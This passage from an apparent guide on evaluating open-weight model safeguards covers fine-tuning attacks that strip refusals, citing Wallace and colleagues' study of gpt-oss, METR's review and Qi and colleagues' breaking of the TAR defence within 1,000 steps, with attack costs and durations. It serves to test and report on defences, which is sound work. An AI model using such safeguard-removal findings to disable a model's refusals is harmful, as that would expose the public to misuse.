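This kind of test measures how dangerous a model becomes after an attack, whether or not its safeguards last. A developer who gets a reassuring result doesn't need to claim that the safeguards are durable. If the attacked model is too dangerous, the release depends on a defence, and the developer needs the kind of test described in the plan above. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level, and they list MLAC, TAR and Booster among the methods developers may then need.

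The study by Wallace and colleagues was limited by its small training sets and simple tools. They note that training on the biology documents removed from the original data might have raised the scores further. They also tested a near-final version of the model instead of the released one. To avoid helping attackers, they published only an outline of the attack, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check how hard they tried.

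Outside reviewers partly made up for this. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. The review was narrow in scope because OpenAI had to be able to carry out each recommendation in 14 business days. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, but says it did not change its conclusions.

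METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them. METR advises developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across releases. If new benchmarks make this impractical, METR suggests sharing the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

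A biology start-up might retrain a model extensively for its own research and then publish the weights, which others could misuse. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded this case because the start-up would have more resources than the assumed attacker. Evaluators can handle such cases by stating which attackers their test leaves out.

Casper and colleagues know of no comparable tests reported by other developers of frontier open-weight models, but official guidance has begun to address the subject. They say that a 2025 overview by the UK AI Security Institute includes tampering tests among the technical safeguards for open-weight models. According to Qi and colleagues, 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests durable safeguards as one possible way to manage misuse. But there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model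 is safe to release openly, so developers largely choose their own attackers and thresholds.

### Wording the result

Qi and colleagues use the TL-15 rating for safes as a model for claims about fine-tuning defences. The rating specifies an expert, a set of tools and a time of 15 minutes. For a fine-tuning defence, the expert corresponds to the attacker's skill and tuning effort, the tools to the kinds of attack in the test, and the time to the budget of steps or compute.

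A claim that gives only the number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstood is easy to misread, because the result also depends on which attacks were tested. Qi and colleagues report that the version of TAR's claim they examined covered fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Their own attacks, with a longer warmup and repeated runs, broke the defence in 1,000 steps.

Unlike a burglar, who may get only one chance at a safe, an attacker can start again from a fresh copy of the weights as often as their budget allows. An attacker who succeeds can also share the modified model with everyone, while a successful burglar has opened only one safe. A claim about open weights should therefore state both the number of attempts and the length of each one.

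An overbroad claim about Model A in the example might read:

> The model is tamper-resistant. Attackers cannot remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

The same results would support this version:

> We tried 40 supervised fine-tuning settings on the defended model and ran the best three with five seeds each, for up to 4,000 steps of 64 examples. No attacked model that kept at least 90% of its released ability scored above 0.09 on StrongREJECT. The same settings raised the undefended model's score to 0.80 within 100 steps. In 20 runs of a held-out attack family, the highest score was 0.14. We did not test reinforcement learning, preference training, prompt attacks or longer runs.

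The developer should also state how much ability the model lost when the defence was applied, and which benchmarks were used to measure the loss. This longer claim is harder to fit in a headline, but it lets other researchers repeat the test or look for an attack outside its limits. It also remains true if someone later breaks the model in 10,000 steps.

A failed test also needs careful wording. For Model B, the developer could say that the defence held for 1,000 steps in the tested attacks but failed at 2,000. It could also give the attacker's cost with and without the search. Just calling the defence "broken" would leave out the delay, which may still be useful.

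### When a delay is worth having

Delaying an attack is useful if it gives someone time to intervene. Nobody will intervene once an attacker has downloaded a model, so a delay helps only if it makes the attack too expensive or too difficult for some of the people who would otherwise try it.

Whether an attacker gives up depends on their resources and circumstances. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. They think this may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A fine-tuning defence may likewise stop an impatient amateur but make no difference to a funded group.

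An attack can remain very cheap even when a defence multiplies the number of steps it takes. Suppose an undefended model breaks after 40 steps and a defended one after 4,000. At the rates assumed above, the attacker's cost rises from about four cents to about four dollars. A developer who reports only the hundredfold increase makes the defence sound much more valuable than it is. A defence would be a much stronger deterrent if it forced the attacker to spend a large part of the original training cost, which is the goal Henderson and colleagues set for task blocking.

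A delay is also less useful when comparable models are available. On most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the attacks. An attacker who finds one model hard to modify could choose another, so a delay matters most for a model well ahead of the alternatives. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a risk in this reasoning. If every developer compares a new model only with existing ones, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous level of capability without any single release seeming to matter.

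Limited claims can also be useful when there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues point out that a defence may make someone less likely to remove a safeguard by accident while training on harmless data. A company adapting a model for customer service has no reason to search for settings that break the model's refusals, so a defence that survives ordinary training can protect the company even if a determined attacker could defeat it. To support that claim, an evaluator should sample the datasets and settings that such companies actually use, and report how often the safeguard survives instead of only the worst run.
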